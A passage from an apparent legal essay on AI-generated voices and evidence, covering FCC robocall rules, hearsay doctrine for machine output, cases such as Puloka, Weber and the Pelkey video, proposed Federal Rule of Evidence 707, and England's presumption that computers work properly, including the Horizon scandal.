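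The proposal also addresses disabled people who make calls with a voice generator, a case that Friot left open. The February ruling seems to cover these callers because no person is speaking, even though a person chooses every word. The FCC proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities without requiring them to prove the disability. The exemption is sensible, and the need for it shows that "no person is speaking" is an imperfect test of what people object to in a machine's call. But the exemption would not cover advertising or telemarketing, so it would not help the disabled salesperson whom NorthStar and Yodel had asked about.

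There are no reports that the FCC has adopted or withdrawn the proposal. Its recent work on the TCPA has focused on other issues. The FCC's draft order from September 2026, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), deals mainly with how people withdraw consent and when banks may send fraud alerts, and its summary does not mention AI disclosure. In October 2025, the agency also proposed simplifying or dropping several older rules on calls, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who’s Calling*.

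Some states have their own disclosure rules. California's Assembly Bill 2905, passed in 2024, requires a person to announce in a natural voice, before an automated message plays, that the message uses a voice generated or significantly altered by AI. But it amended an older law about equipment that plays a "prerecorded message", so an agent that composes its sentences during the call may fall outside it. The word "prerecorded" raises the same difficulty in the TCPA, but the TCPA also covers "artificial" voices, an alternative the California law lacks. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, also from 2024, avoids the difficulty by defining generative AI partly by its unscripted output. As amended in 2025, it generally requires a business to disclose that a customer is talking to AI if the customer clearly asks. This suits AI agents better, but it does little for customers who never suspect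 they are talking to one.

Federal regulators might override such laws. In December 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules (Roy (2025), in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). A standard for models would not necessarily affect state rules on what callers must tell the people they call.

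### Political calls without consent

Political groups already have some freedom to use artificial voices. Since 1992 the FCC has let callers play noncommercial recordings to home lines without consent, though it now limits the number of calls. On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the agency to allow noncommercial political calls to mobile phones as well, including calls with AI-generated voices. The group did not dispute that generated voices are artificial, and its request for an exemption makes sense only if they are.

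The petition proposes the same conditions that apply to home lines. A caller could make no more than three calls to a number in any 30 days and would have to offer an automated way to opt out, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). The group argues that the current rules discourage political speech and that AI calling would help it reach voters in more languages. It also points out that the FCC lets companies call mobile phones about package deliveries without consent. The group's president, David McIntosh, argued that talking to voters deserves at least as much constitutional protection as telling customers about their parcels, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

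Opponents emphasise the volume of calls and the risk of deception. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The National Consumer Law Center warned of deepfakes that imitate familiar voices (Rouzer 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*).

The worry about volume seems stronger than the worry about deception. The limit of three calls applies to each caller, and the petition seeks the exemption for political callers in general. If twenty groups were campaigning in one district, each could call the same voter three times, or sixty calls in total in the month before an election. AI agents make calls cheap enough for this to be realistic. Some state and federal laws against misleading or intimidating voters would still apply to deceptive calls, but they require proof of what the caller said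 and perhaps why, whereas the consent rule requires neither. The FCC used the TCPA to fine two men about $5.1 million for calls in 2020 that falsely warned people in majority-Black areas against voting by mail. An exemption would remove a simple way to punish such callers.

McIntosh's comparison with delivery calls is a reasonable complaint about unequal treatment, but a court can remedy that by removing an exception instead of extending it. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants challenged the TCPA's ban on automated calls to mobile phones because it favoured calls collecting government debts. The Supreme Court agreed that this was unconstitutional, but it struck down only the exception for debt collectors and left the ban in place, so the consultants still could not make their calls. Delivery notices also differ from campaign messages because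 the recipient has usually ordered the package.

An exemption would have a firmer legal basis than the 2024 ruling, because the Act expressly authorises the FCC to exempt calls to mobile phones if the recipient does not have to pay for them. *McLaughlin* lets judges disagree with the agency about what "artificial" means, but it does not take away powers that Congress expressly gave the agency. Comments on the petition closed on 19 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections for which Club for Growth wanted the exemption. No decision had been reported by early December.

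## Whether a machine's words are hearsay

The internet company's customer also has to prove what the AI agent told her. Her evidence is a speech-recognition model's transcript of the recording, and the company may object that the transcript is hearsay.

If a neighbour tells a police officer that the getaway car was red, the hearsay rule usually stops the officer from repeating this at trial to prove the car's colour, because the defence cannot ask the neighbour how far away she was standing. The rule has many exceptions for statements that lawmakers thought reliable or necessary, such as routine business records and the last words of a dying victim.

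The promise of free cancellation is not hearsay, and it would not be if a human agent had made it. A promise matters because one party made it to another, so the customer only has to show that the agent spoke the words. (Whether they bind the company is a separate question.) The transcript is harder because it in effect claims that the agent spoke these words on this date, and she relies on that claim being true. If a typist had transcribed the recording, the company could object that the typist was not in court to answer questions, but American law does not give it that objection when software made the transcript.

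### Why the rule leaves machines out

Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement is something that a person says, writes or does in order to assert a fact, and the declarant is the person who made it. The textbook *Understanding Evidence* (2018) notes that this wording leaves out radar and tracking dogs. It says that dogs and devices can be unreliable but treats that as a problem of scientific proof.

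The best-known ruling on laboratory instruments is *United States v. Washington*, which the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Virginia, decided in 2007. Three technicians ran Dwonne Washington's blood through machines that printed about 20 pages of data and graphs. Barry Levine, the laboratory's director, had not seen the blood or run any of the tests, but he testified from the printouts that it contained alcohol and the drug PCP. Washington argued that the technicians should have testified. No technician had looked at the blood and concluded that it contained PCP, and the judges replied that "the machine printout is the only source of the statement" (quoted on the legal blog South Carolina Appellate Law, 2007).

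Judge Michael dissented. He would have treated a computer's output as a person's statement unless the computer produced it "without any human assistance or input", a phrase quoted in a defence lawyer's post, Katz Justice's *If humans input data into a machine the confrontation clause is implicated*. Taken literally, this test would make almost all computer output a person's statement, because somebody has to load the machine. But the dissent had a point about these printouts. Each page began with the date, the operator's name and an identification of the sample. An instrument can detect PCP in a vial, but the jury had to rely on people to know that the blood in it was Washington's.

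The Ninth Circuit drew a similar distinction in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a case about a Google Earth tack at the Mexican border that Andrea Roth uses as an example. Judge Alex Kozinski reasoned that the satellite picture, like a photograph, makes no assertion, but that a tack labelled with coordinates asserts that the marked spot lies at those coordinates. The tack would have been hearsay only if a person had placed it by hand, and nobody at the trial had explained how it got there. The judges therefore typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical tack, which satisfied them that the program had placed it.

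This reasoning identifies a separate source for each part of the output. The program determined the tack's position on the picture, but the coordinates came from a border agent's handheld satellite device, and a person had typed them in. This caused little difficulty here because the agent testified. If she had not, the defendant could have objected to her record of the coordinates but not to the tack.

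### Analysts who report what a machine found

In criminal trials, the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause adds a second barrier by giving defendants the right to confront the "witnesses against" them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot use an absent person's "testimonial" statement unless that person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. A testimonial statement is, roughly, one made to serve as evidence. Legislators cannot create exceptions to this right as they can to the hearsay rule.

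The Supreme Court has applied the right to confront witnesses to forensic laboratory reports. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used analysts' sworn certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the analysts were witnesses and had to appear. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had measured a driver's blood alcohol was on unpaid leave, and a colleague testified in his place. The state's highest court had accepted this because, in its view, the analyst merely copied down the machine's number. The Supreme Court disagreed, again by five to four, because the analyst had also certified facts that the number did not show: that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that it was the right sample and that he had followed the procedure.

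In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested the suspected drugs had left the laboratory, so a different expert read her notes and gave what he called his own opinion. Arizona argued that her notes were used only to explain that opinion. Justice Elena Kagan answered that the notes supported the opinion only if they were true, so the jury was in effect hearing the absent analyst's claims. The Court left the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial. The federal committee on evidence rules reports that many lower courts now forbid experts to rely on an absent analyst's testimonial report, although Rule 703 expressly allows experts to use inadmissible hearsay (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026)).

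In the Washington case, Levine did something close to what the substitute expert did in Smith's, but he relied on printouts. The Supreme Court has never held that a bare printout is testimony, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that *Bullcoming* did not involve one. The Seventh Circuit has asked how anyone could cross-examine a gas chromatograph, the instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample.

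These rulings give laboratories an odd incentive to automate, because the more people who handle a test, the more witnesses the prosecution has to produce. If a robot loaded the vials and a language model wrote the report, including the sentence "the sample contained cocaine", there would be no analyst to testify, as the Court required in 2011. The defendant would have nobody to confront, although the report might contain more errors than an analyst's.

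### Text from a language model

California's rule also requires a human declarant, so AI output often avoids hearsay objections entirely. Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* calls this a "hearsay paradox". Machines were exempted because their output was more like a physical trace than testimony, but generated text makes assertions in sentences, so it is much closer to testimony.

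A language model can also go wrong in ways that an instrument cannot. A breath tester might show 0.09 when the true figure is 0.07, and an expert can estimate how often that happens. But a language model can invent a second driver and describe them in the same fluent prose as the rest of its account.

If a doctor testified that a drug was dangerous and her only basis was something she had read, the other side could object that she was repeating what absent authors had written. A chatbot that gives the same answer also draws on text that people wrote, but usually nobody can identify which text, and Rule 801 has no category for a claim assembled from the writing of millions of people.

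American courts have had few chances to consider whether a machine's words are hearsay. In *Malia v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, the insurer relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models, artificial intelligence, radar data and "real-world observations". A federal judge in Tennessee ruled in July 2025 that the report was not hearsay because it contained raw machine data, following an appeals court's ruling on logs of fax transmissions. A fax log is a poor comparison because the wind system interpreted its inputs, and people may have made some of the observations. The system was not a chatbot, so the ruling is only indirect authority on generated text.

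internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* (2025) asks whether someone could exploit such rulings by feeding a witness's account into a chatbot and offering the output as machine-generated. The author expects judges to see through this, because the output would only restyle what a person had claimed. That seems right when somebody can produce the prompt. When nobody kept it, the opponent will struggle to show that the text repeats a human claim at all.

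More often, the model's text has only supported a human witness's testimony. In 2025 a federal court in New York let an expert on axe design testify although he had consulted ChatGPT, because he used it only to confirm what he had already written (Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*). The other side could question him about it. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answer is hearsay when it is offered by itself to prove that its contents are true.

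### Translations, summaries and police reports

Machine translation fits the existing law best. Many American courts treat a competent interpreter as a conduit, so that the translated words count as the original speaker's. Judges consider who supplied the interpreter, how skilled the interpreter was and whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead. A translation program has no such motive, but its accuracy varies and it does not flag ambiguous phrases. In 2018 a federal judge in Kansas threw out drug evidence after a state trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search his car, and the Spanish came out closer to "Can I find the car?"

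In September 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Tampa rejected a translated text message offered as evidence in a contract dispute. According to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge* (2026), the translator had relied on AI and had also sent the original message. A court would have worried about a sender translating his own message even without AI, so the ruling is weak evidence of hostility to machine translation. The parties can hire a human to retranslate a text message because the original survives, but a conversation translated by a phone app may leave no record to check.

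A summary selects what to include, which a translation should not do. Suppose a detective interviews a witness for two hours and a model turns the recording into one page. When one person's statement contains another's, federal law requires a hearsay exception for each. A summary written by the detective would therefore have two layers of hearsay, the witness's account and the detective's version of it. The model's summary has only one, since the model is not a person, even though it may have turned "I think he had something shiny" into "she saw a knife". Courts generally won't let a lawyer confront a witness with an officer's summary as if it were her own words unless she signed or approved it, and there is good reason to treat a model's summary the same way. The recording is also better evidence of what she said.

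Police reports are the mixed case with the largest practical effect. Draft One, which the body-camera maker Axon launched in 2024, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. The signed report is legally the officer's statement, so the software's role is not part of the hearsay analysis, even though its errors can remain in the report. A Utah television station reported that one police department testing software of this kind got a report saying an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background.

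Any officer would notice that before signing. Plausible errors, such as attributing a passenger's words to the driver, are more worrying. Federal prosecutors usually cannot put an officer's written observations before a criminal jury, but reports also influence charges, bail and plea bargains, where there is no jury and the hearsay rule mostly does not apply. Officers also reread their reports before testifying. An officer who read the model's account first may come to remember events that way, and cross-examination will then show only that he is sincere. If his testimony contradicts the report, he can blame the software for the difference.

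The first draft would show which words were the officer's and which were the software's, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep it. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, told police that they would not accept reports written with AI. A California law that took effect in January 2026 lets police use such software if they disclose it and keep the first draft, and it provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. This seems a sensible compromise, since it gives defence lawyers a draft to compare with the signed report.

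### Christopher Pelkey's video

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother delivered a message she had written forgiving his killer. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that Wales described trimming the likeness's beard and inserting laughs. The video opened with a disclosure that the likeness was made with AI. Judge Todd Lang told the court, "I loved that AI," and said the forgiveness felt genuine.

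Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, the longest term available. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The strict rules of evidence do not govern sentencing, so the judges asked whether the video was reliable enough for a fair hearing. The state argued that it was, because the siblings had been close and the script matched something Pelkey had written. The judges replied that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes the victim would have said and the victim's own voice. They found that the opening disclosure did not solve this problem, because the likeness also called the video a true representation of who Pelkey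 was. They did not object to the genuine footage of him in the same video (Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*).

The harm to Horcasitas is not obvious, since a plea for forgiveness ought to help a defendant. The court admitted that it could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence. A warm, forgiving victim may have made the killing seem worse. Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so he faced a demanding standard on appeal, and the judges could easily have found that he did not meet it. But Lang had spoken of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness", which suggests that he took Wales's sentences as evidence of what her brother felt.

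For hearsay purposes, the video had a human declarant, Wales, who chose every word and was in the courtroom. The model changed who seemed to be speaking. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that Wales is prepared to read the same script aloud when Lang sentences Horcasitas again. That would be lawful, and the judge would hear it as a sister's belief about her brother.

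### Roth's proposal

The simplest reform, striking the word "person" from Rule 801, would lead courts to exclude a great deal of useful machine output, including much that businesses and police rely on every day. This is because the exceptions that make the hearsay rule workable depend on human speakers. Haub Advocacy, a blog at Pace University's law school, points out that a dying declaration depends on the speaker's state of mind, and that even a business record needs a human custodian to vouch for it.

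Roth argues that some machines have credibility at stake, but she wants the law to pursue the purposes of the hearsay rule by other methods. An opponent would get access to the machine before trial and could run it on other inputs. Lawyers could obtain a program's earlier outputs, as they can a witness's earlier statements, and show the jury where the outputs conflict. Lawmakers could set standards for designing and operating the machine, or bar juries from convicting on its output without supporting evidence. Roth would also count some machines as "witnesses against" a defendant under the Confrontation Clause, and would satisfy the defendant's right to confront them through this kind of testing.

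The Seventh Circuit's question about the gas chromatograph does not defeat this proposal, because the opponent would test the machine outside the courtroom. A better objection is that most breath tests are routine, and a right to investigate each device could make ordinary drink-driving cases slow and expensive. Companies also guard their source code as a trade secret. A language model's code would reveal little anyway, because its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, and nobody can tell from billions of numbers why it produced a given sentence. Rerunning the model is more promising, but only if the developer still offers the version that produced the evidence.

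Others object to the word "credibility". They argue that a machine can be neither honest nor dishonest, and that jurors who hear a lawyer "impeach" a program may start to think of it as a witness. Courts could instead apply the reliability tests they already use for experts, as proposed federal Rule 707 would require. Much of Roth's proposal would still work, because an opponent who can rerun a system learns about its mistakes whether lawyers call that testing its credibility or its reliability.

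Asking the machine about itself does not work nearly as well. In 2024 a New York judge, Jonathan Schopf, learned that an expert had checked his figures with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot. The judge asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* reports that it answered more cautiously than the expert had. But Copilot only generated a likely reply to a question about reliability, whereas a witness who admits doubt under cross-examination is recalling how she reached her answer. Copilot might have given the same reply if every figure had been right.

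### Section 129 in England and Wales

English criminal law also limits its hearsay rule to statements made by people, but it has a separate rule for machines. Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 applies when a representation of fact "is made otherwise than by a person" but depends for its accuracy on information that a person supplied, directly or indirectly. The prosecution or defence can use the representation to prove the fact only if they also prove that the information was accurate. The section preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or calibrated.

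This is a narrower version of Judge Michael's concern. In Washington's case, an English court would have accepted the instruments' measurements but required proof that the technicians had labelled the blood correctly. For the Google Earth tack, the prosecution would have had to prove that the coordinates were accurate.

Language models strain section 129 in two ways. First, their answers depend indirectly on information that millions of people supplied in the training text, and nobody could prove all of it accurate. Read literally, the section would therefore exclude nearly every chatbot answer. If a judge instead treated training as part of building the machine, only the prompt would count as supplied information, and the section would exclude very few answers. This second reading seems more workable, but it exposes the other problem, which is that section 129 guards only against inaccurate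 input. A model can produce a false account from an accurate recording.

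## How courts test the reliability of machine output

Courts need a way to judge a machine's process as well as its input, because the machine can introduce errors itself. American federal courts have two relevant rules, one much stricter than the other.

### Two standards of proof

A party offering an exhibit must first authenticate it by showing that it is what the party says it is. Usually a witness who knows the item can do this. No witness can do it for an X-ray, because nobody has seen the inside of the patient's chest. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, drafted with X-rays and computers in mind, therefore lets a party authenticate such output with evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result".

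The standard of proof is low. The judge only has to find that a reasonable jury could believe the process is accurate.

Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, is stricter than Rule 901(b)(9). The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on enough facts, that the expert's principles and methods are reliable, and that the expert applied them reliably to the case. Judges often consider whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. If a judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a face-matching program is reliable, but can see how a jury might be convinced that it is, the program's match would pass under Rule 901(b)(9), but an expert who relied on the program would fail under Rule 702.

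Some states, including New York and Washington, use an older test for scientific evidence, which comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about an early lie detector. Courts in these states ask whether specialists in the field generally accept the method.

### Analysis with no expert

If an expert relies on a program's output, Rule 702 applies to the expert's opinion. It is much less clear what happens when a party offers the output alone. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of a facial recognition match that reaches the jury through someone who only "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. A party may not need a witness at all, because Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic process produces accurate results.

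The Justice Department thinks Rule 702 already covers such evidence, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. This view has some merit, since another rule prevents ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that need specialised knowledge. But the person who ran the program can truthfully say that she is only reporting what the screen showed, not giving an opinion. Rule 702 applies to "a witness who is qualified as an expert", and a program is not a witness. A judge who reads the rules literally could admit the match after checking only that it came from the program.

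### How courts have used Rule 901(b)(9)

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, looked at how often courts use the weaker rule. A search for federal opinions between 1 January 2020 and 1 April 2026 found only nineteen that discussed authentication under it, twelve in civil cases and seven in criminal ones. The courts held the evidence admissible, or potentially admissible, in twelve of the nineteen.

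Only two of the parties offering evidence had relied on Rule 901(b)(9). In eight cases the other side brought up the rule, often to complain that the first party should have used it. Judges usually had an easier option, and thirteen of the opinions also discussed testimony from a witness with knowledge of the item. The court still held the evidence admissible, or potentially admissible, in ten of the seventeen cases where the party offering it had not relied on the rule.

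Almost all the evidence came from computers, phones and tracking devices. In one case, the jury heard that a woman had used an Apple AirTag to track missing mail, although she was "not familiar with the internal operations of the device". Only one of the nineteen cases, a 2025 prosecution in New York, involved AI. The government had spreadsheets of encrypted messages that someone had allegedly used AI to decrypt and organise. The judge refused to admit them all in advance, because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information.

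Both supporters and opponents of a new rule could use these numbers. Nineteen opinions in more than six years suggest that the rule matters little, although the essay acknowledges that uncontroversial uses leave no written opinion. The search also could not find cases in which a program's output reached a jury unquestioned, which are the cases that worry people who want a stricter rule.

Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because it confuses whether evidence is authentic with whether it is accurate. A breath tester's printout can be authentic, meaning it came from the machine the prosecutor says it did, and still give the wrong figure. The essay agrees that accuracy does not belong in a rule about authentication, but would keep the provision for now because it may be the only check on non-AI computer evidence introduced through an ordinary witness.

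### The sharpened video in State v. Puloka

Joshua Puloka faced murder charges over a 2021 shooting at a bar near Seattle that killed three people. He said he had acted in self-defence. A bystander had filmed part of the incident on a phone. The defence had a video editor sharpen the blurred footage with Topaz, a program that uses AI to enlarge and clarify video. The prosecution objected to the sharpened version.

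In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded a phone video that had been enhanced with Topaz software. The enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so roughly fifteen of every sixteen had no counterpart in the recording. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, but it calculates them from neighbouring pixels with a fixed formula. Topaz generates them from what its model learned from other videos, so a sharp edge that looks like a hand may be there because hands in the training footage looked like that. McCullough wrote that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown".

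Washington courts apply the *Frye* test, so the outcome depended partly on whose acceptance of the tools counted. The editor could say that people in his business used them routinely. McCullough looked instead to forensic video analysts, who had not accepted this kind of enhancement for establishing what happened. That was surely the right group, because film-makers judge a picture by how convincing it is, not by the accuracy a jury needs. He also thought the video would confuse the jury and lead to a trial within the trial about how the software worked.

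Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) criticises the ruling for putting an "unduly onerous" burden on AI evidence by applying several evidentiary standards at once. The criticism is reasonable in general. At the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, the judge questioned whether enlarging a video on an iPad might alter it and expected the prosecution to find an expert within minutes, which it could not do. A court that treated every phone's zoom as suspect would waste a lot of time. But the criticism is weaker for Puloka's video, because the jury could still watch the original and the defence lost only detail that the phone had never captured.

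### Three answers from Copilot in Matter of Weber

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot whether it was reliable enough for court, and also ran a more useful test. A beneficiary of a family trust had objected that the trustee kept a property in the Bahamas for too long. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned if the trustee had sold the property and invested the money. He had checked his figures with Copilot, but could not remember what he had asked it or say what sources it had used.

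Schopf asked Copilot on each of three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021.

| Computer | Copilot's answer |
|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 |
| Second | $948,209.63 |
| Third | a little more than $951,000 |

None of the answers matched Ranson's. The highest and lowest differed by only about 0.3 per cent. Schopf acknowledged that the difference was small, but he thought any variation cast doubt on the program as a source of evidence. Anyone with the fund's published returns can work out the one correct answer in a spreadsheet, which will give the same result every time.

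The judge's test measured consistency rather than accuracy. Three identical answers could all have been wrong, and a developer can make a model repeat itself by fixing its random seed. Comparing Copilot's answers with a proper calculation would have shown how far off they were. A chatbot that runs a calculation program, as many now do, should give the same figure each time if it looks up the same fund data. So the case is better evidence about a chatbot's unaided arithmetic in 2024 than about AI calculations generally. Still, it shows how easily a judge can follow Roth's recommendation to rerun the machine.

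Schopf had other objections to Ranson's estimate, so the case did not depend on Copilot. He ruled more broadly that lawyers must tell the other side before offering AI-generated evidence, and that the court should then hold a *Frye* hearing to decide whether to admit it. The ruling came from a single county's Surrogate's Court, which handles wills and trusts, and does not bind other New York courts. The disclosure requirement is probably the more valuable half, because nobody can test a program without knowing that the expert used it.

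### Proposed Rule 707

The advisory committee began studying AI evidence in October 2023. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish a draft of a new Rule 707, with the Justice Department casting the only vote against. "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved," Furman said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

The version released for comment on 15 August 2025 had two sentences. The first covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would have had to satisfy Rule 702 if a human witness had given it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The second sentence exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". Law360 reported that an earlier draft had said "basic scientific instruments", and neither version defined its phrase.

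Under this rule, a prosecutor with a facial recognition match could no longer rely on the person who ran the search. She would have to show that the system was reliable, for example with tests of how often it confused two people in photographs of similar quality.

The committee held two public hearings, on 15 and 29 January 2026, and had received more than 70 written comments by the time the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules met in May.

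### What counts as a machine

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limited government, objected that the draft did not define "machine" and would cover any computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, said the phrase would include household appliances and mobile phones, whose output courts accept as evidence every day without an expert.

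The *Texas Law Review* essay supports this objection well. The evidence in all nineteen of its cases seems to fit the phrase "machine-generated evidence", although only one case involved AI. On that reading, the woman with the AirTag might have needed an expert on satellite positioning and Bluetooth.

The exception for simple scientific instruments did not help much. At the second hearing, a witness asked what such an instrument was, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026). The committee gave electric scales and blood pressure machines as examples of devices outside the rule. A breath tester is harder to classify because it looks simple to the driver but depends on software that defence lawyers have challenged for years. Defendants would therefore dispute a prosecutor's claim that it is simple.

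Andrea Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The new term is better because it distinguishes a stored email from a program's judgment that two faces match. Some hard cases remain, though, because an AirTag's location is also a conclusion that software draws from radio signals.

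### Other arguments over the draft

Some witnesses objected to borrowing the requirements of Rule 702. One, in testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published before the first hearing, said that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit models and algorithms. This is a real difficulty for generative models, because nobody can name the principles that led a language model to a particular sentence in the way a chemist can name those behind her analysis. A judge would have to either exclude nearly everything such models produce or accept a record of accurate results in place of an explanation. Accepting the record seems sensible, but the draft did not say whether it was allowed. Separate standards for machines would also create a problem, since the same output would face one test when an expert presented it and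 another when no expert did.

The Washington Legal Foundation also argued that the draft would encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that explains how to get machine analysis admitted without an expert might encourage lawyers to try. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". She seems right about the law, but lawyers may still be more willing to offer such evidence without an expert once a rule describes how.

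The Justice Department objected mainly that the draft rule addressed a future problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*). Criminal defendants have the most to lose from waiting, because the police and prosecutors choose the software and the defence often can't afford an expert to examine it.

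### The revised draft

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. It agreed instead to study the results of a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and to organise a symposium of litigators and technology specialists (Overley 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*). It also rewrote the draft.

The new version covers "a product of artificial intelligence" and drops the word "machine" and the exception for simple instruments. It lists the four requirements of Rule 702 instead of referring to them. The party offering the evidence must give the other side reasonable notice and must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof, such as independent validation tests.

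A rule about evidence offered without an expert can still require one, because explaining how a face-matching system works is different from saying, as one's own opinion, that the faces match. The main drawback is cost. An expert's fee is small in a murder trial, but it could exceed the whole sum in dispute when a customer contests a cancellation fee.

The requirement might not apply to the customer's machine-made transcript. Anyone who can hear the recording can type out what it says, so a human typist would not normally have to qualify as an expert, and the rule would then not apply to the software either. If the call had been in Spanish and a model had translated it, the requirement would probably apply, because courts treat translation as skilled work.

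The draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. Congress used the same definition in a 2020 statute, before most people had heard of generative models. The definition does not mention producing text, images or sound, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development added to its own definition in 2023. A lawyer could argue that a program like Topaz makes pictures, not predictions. The opposing lawyer would be technically correct to answer that every added pixel is a prediction, but the drafters could have prevented the argument by adding the word "content". The definition may be too broad in other respects, since an old program that forecasts sales from a formula also makes predictions.

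The committee met on 15 October 2026. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the corporate defence group Lawyers for Civil Justice, says that the October symposium was to consider whether the courts need Rule 707 or Rule 901(c), a companion draft on deepfakes. As of early December, nobody had reported a decision to republish Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, partly because AI is hard to define.

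Since the changes are substantial, the committee would have to publish the new text for comment again. The rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, six years after the committee started work. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the delay may reveal whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. That seems optimistic. If judges admit unreliable output because nobody challenges it, the problem could grow with little trace in published opinions.

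No state appears to have a rule like 707 in force. The Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) put the federal proposal on its December 2025 agenda, and other states may well wait for the federal committee. Until then, state judges will decide these questions case by case, as McCullough and Schopf did.

### Britain's presumption that computers work

In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption is broader than the one about mechanical devices that section 129 preserves, because it has come to cover large computer systems as well as simple instruments. A party offering a computer's results usually doesn't have to show that the process is accurate until the other side produces some sign of a fault, whereas an American party may have to show this from the start.

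Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors once had to show that a computer had been operating properly before relying on its output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997 because it thought such proof was becoming impractical and most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Parliament agreed, and the requirement ended in 2000.

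The Post Office was then installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Horizon sometimes reported that money was missing when it was not. The Post Office demanded the money from sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that involved Horizon data.

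Lee Castleton ran a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, and repeatedly called the helpline about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 a judge found that Horizon had been working properly. Castleton had to pay £321,000 in legal costs and went bankrupt.

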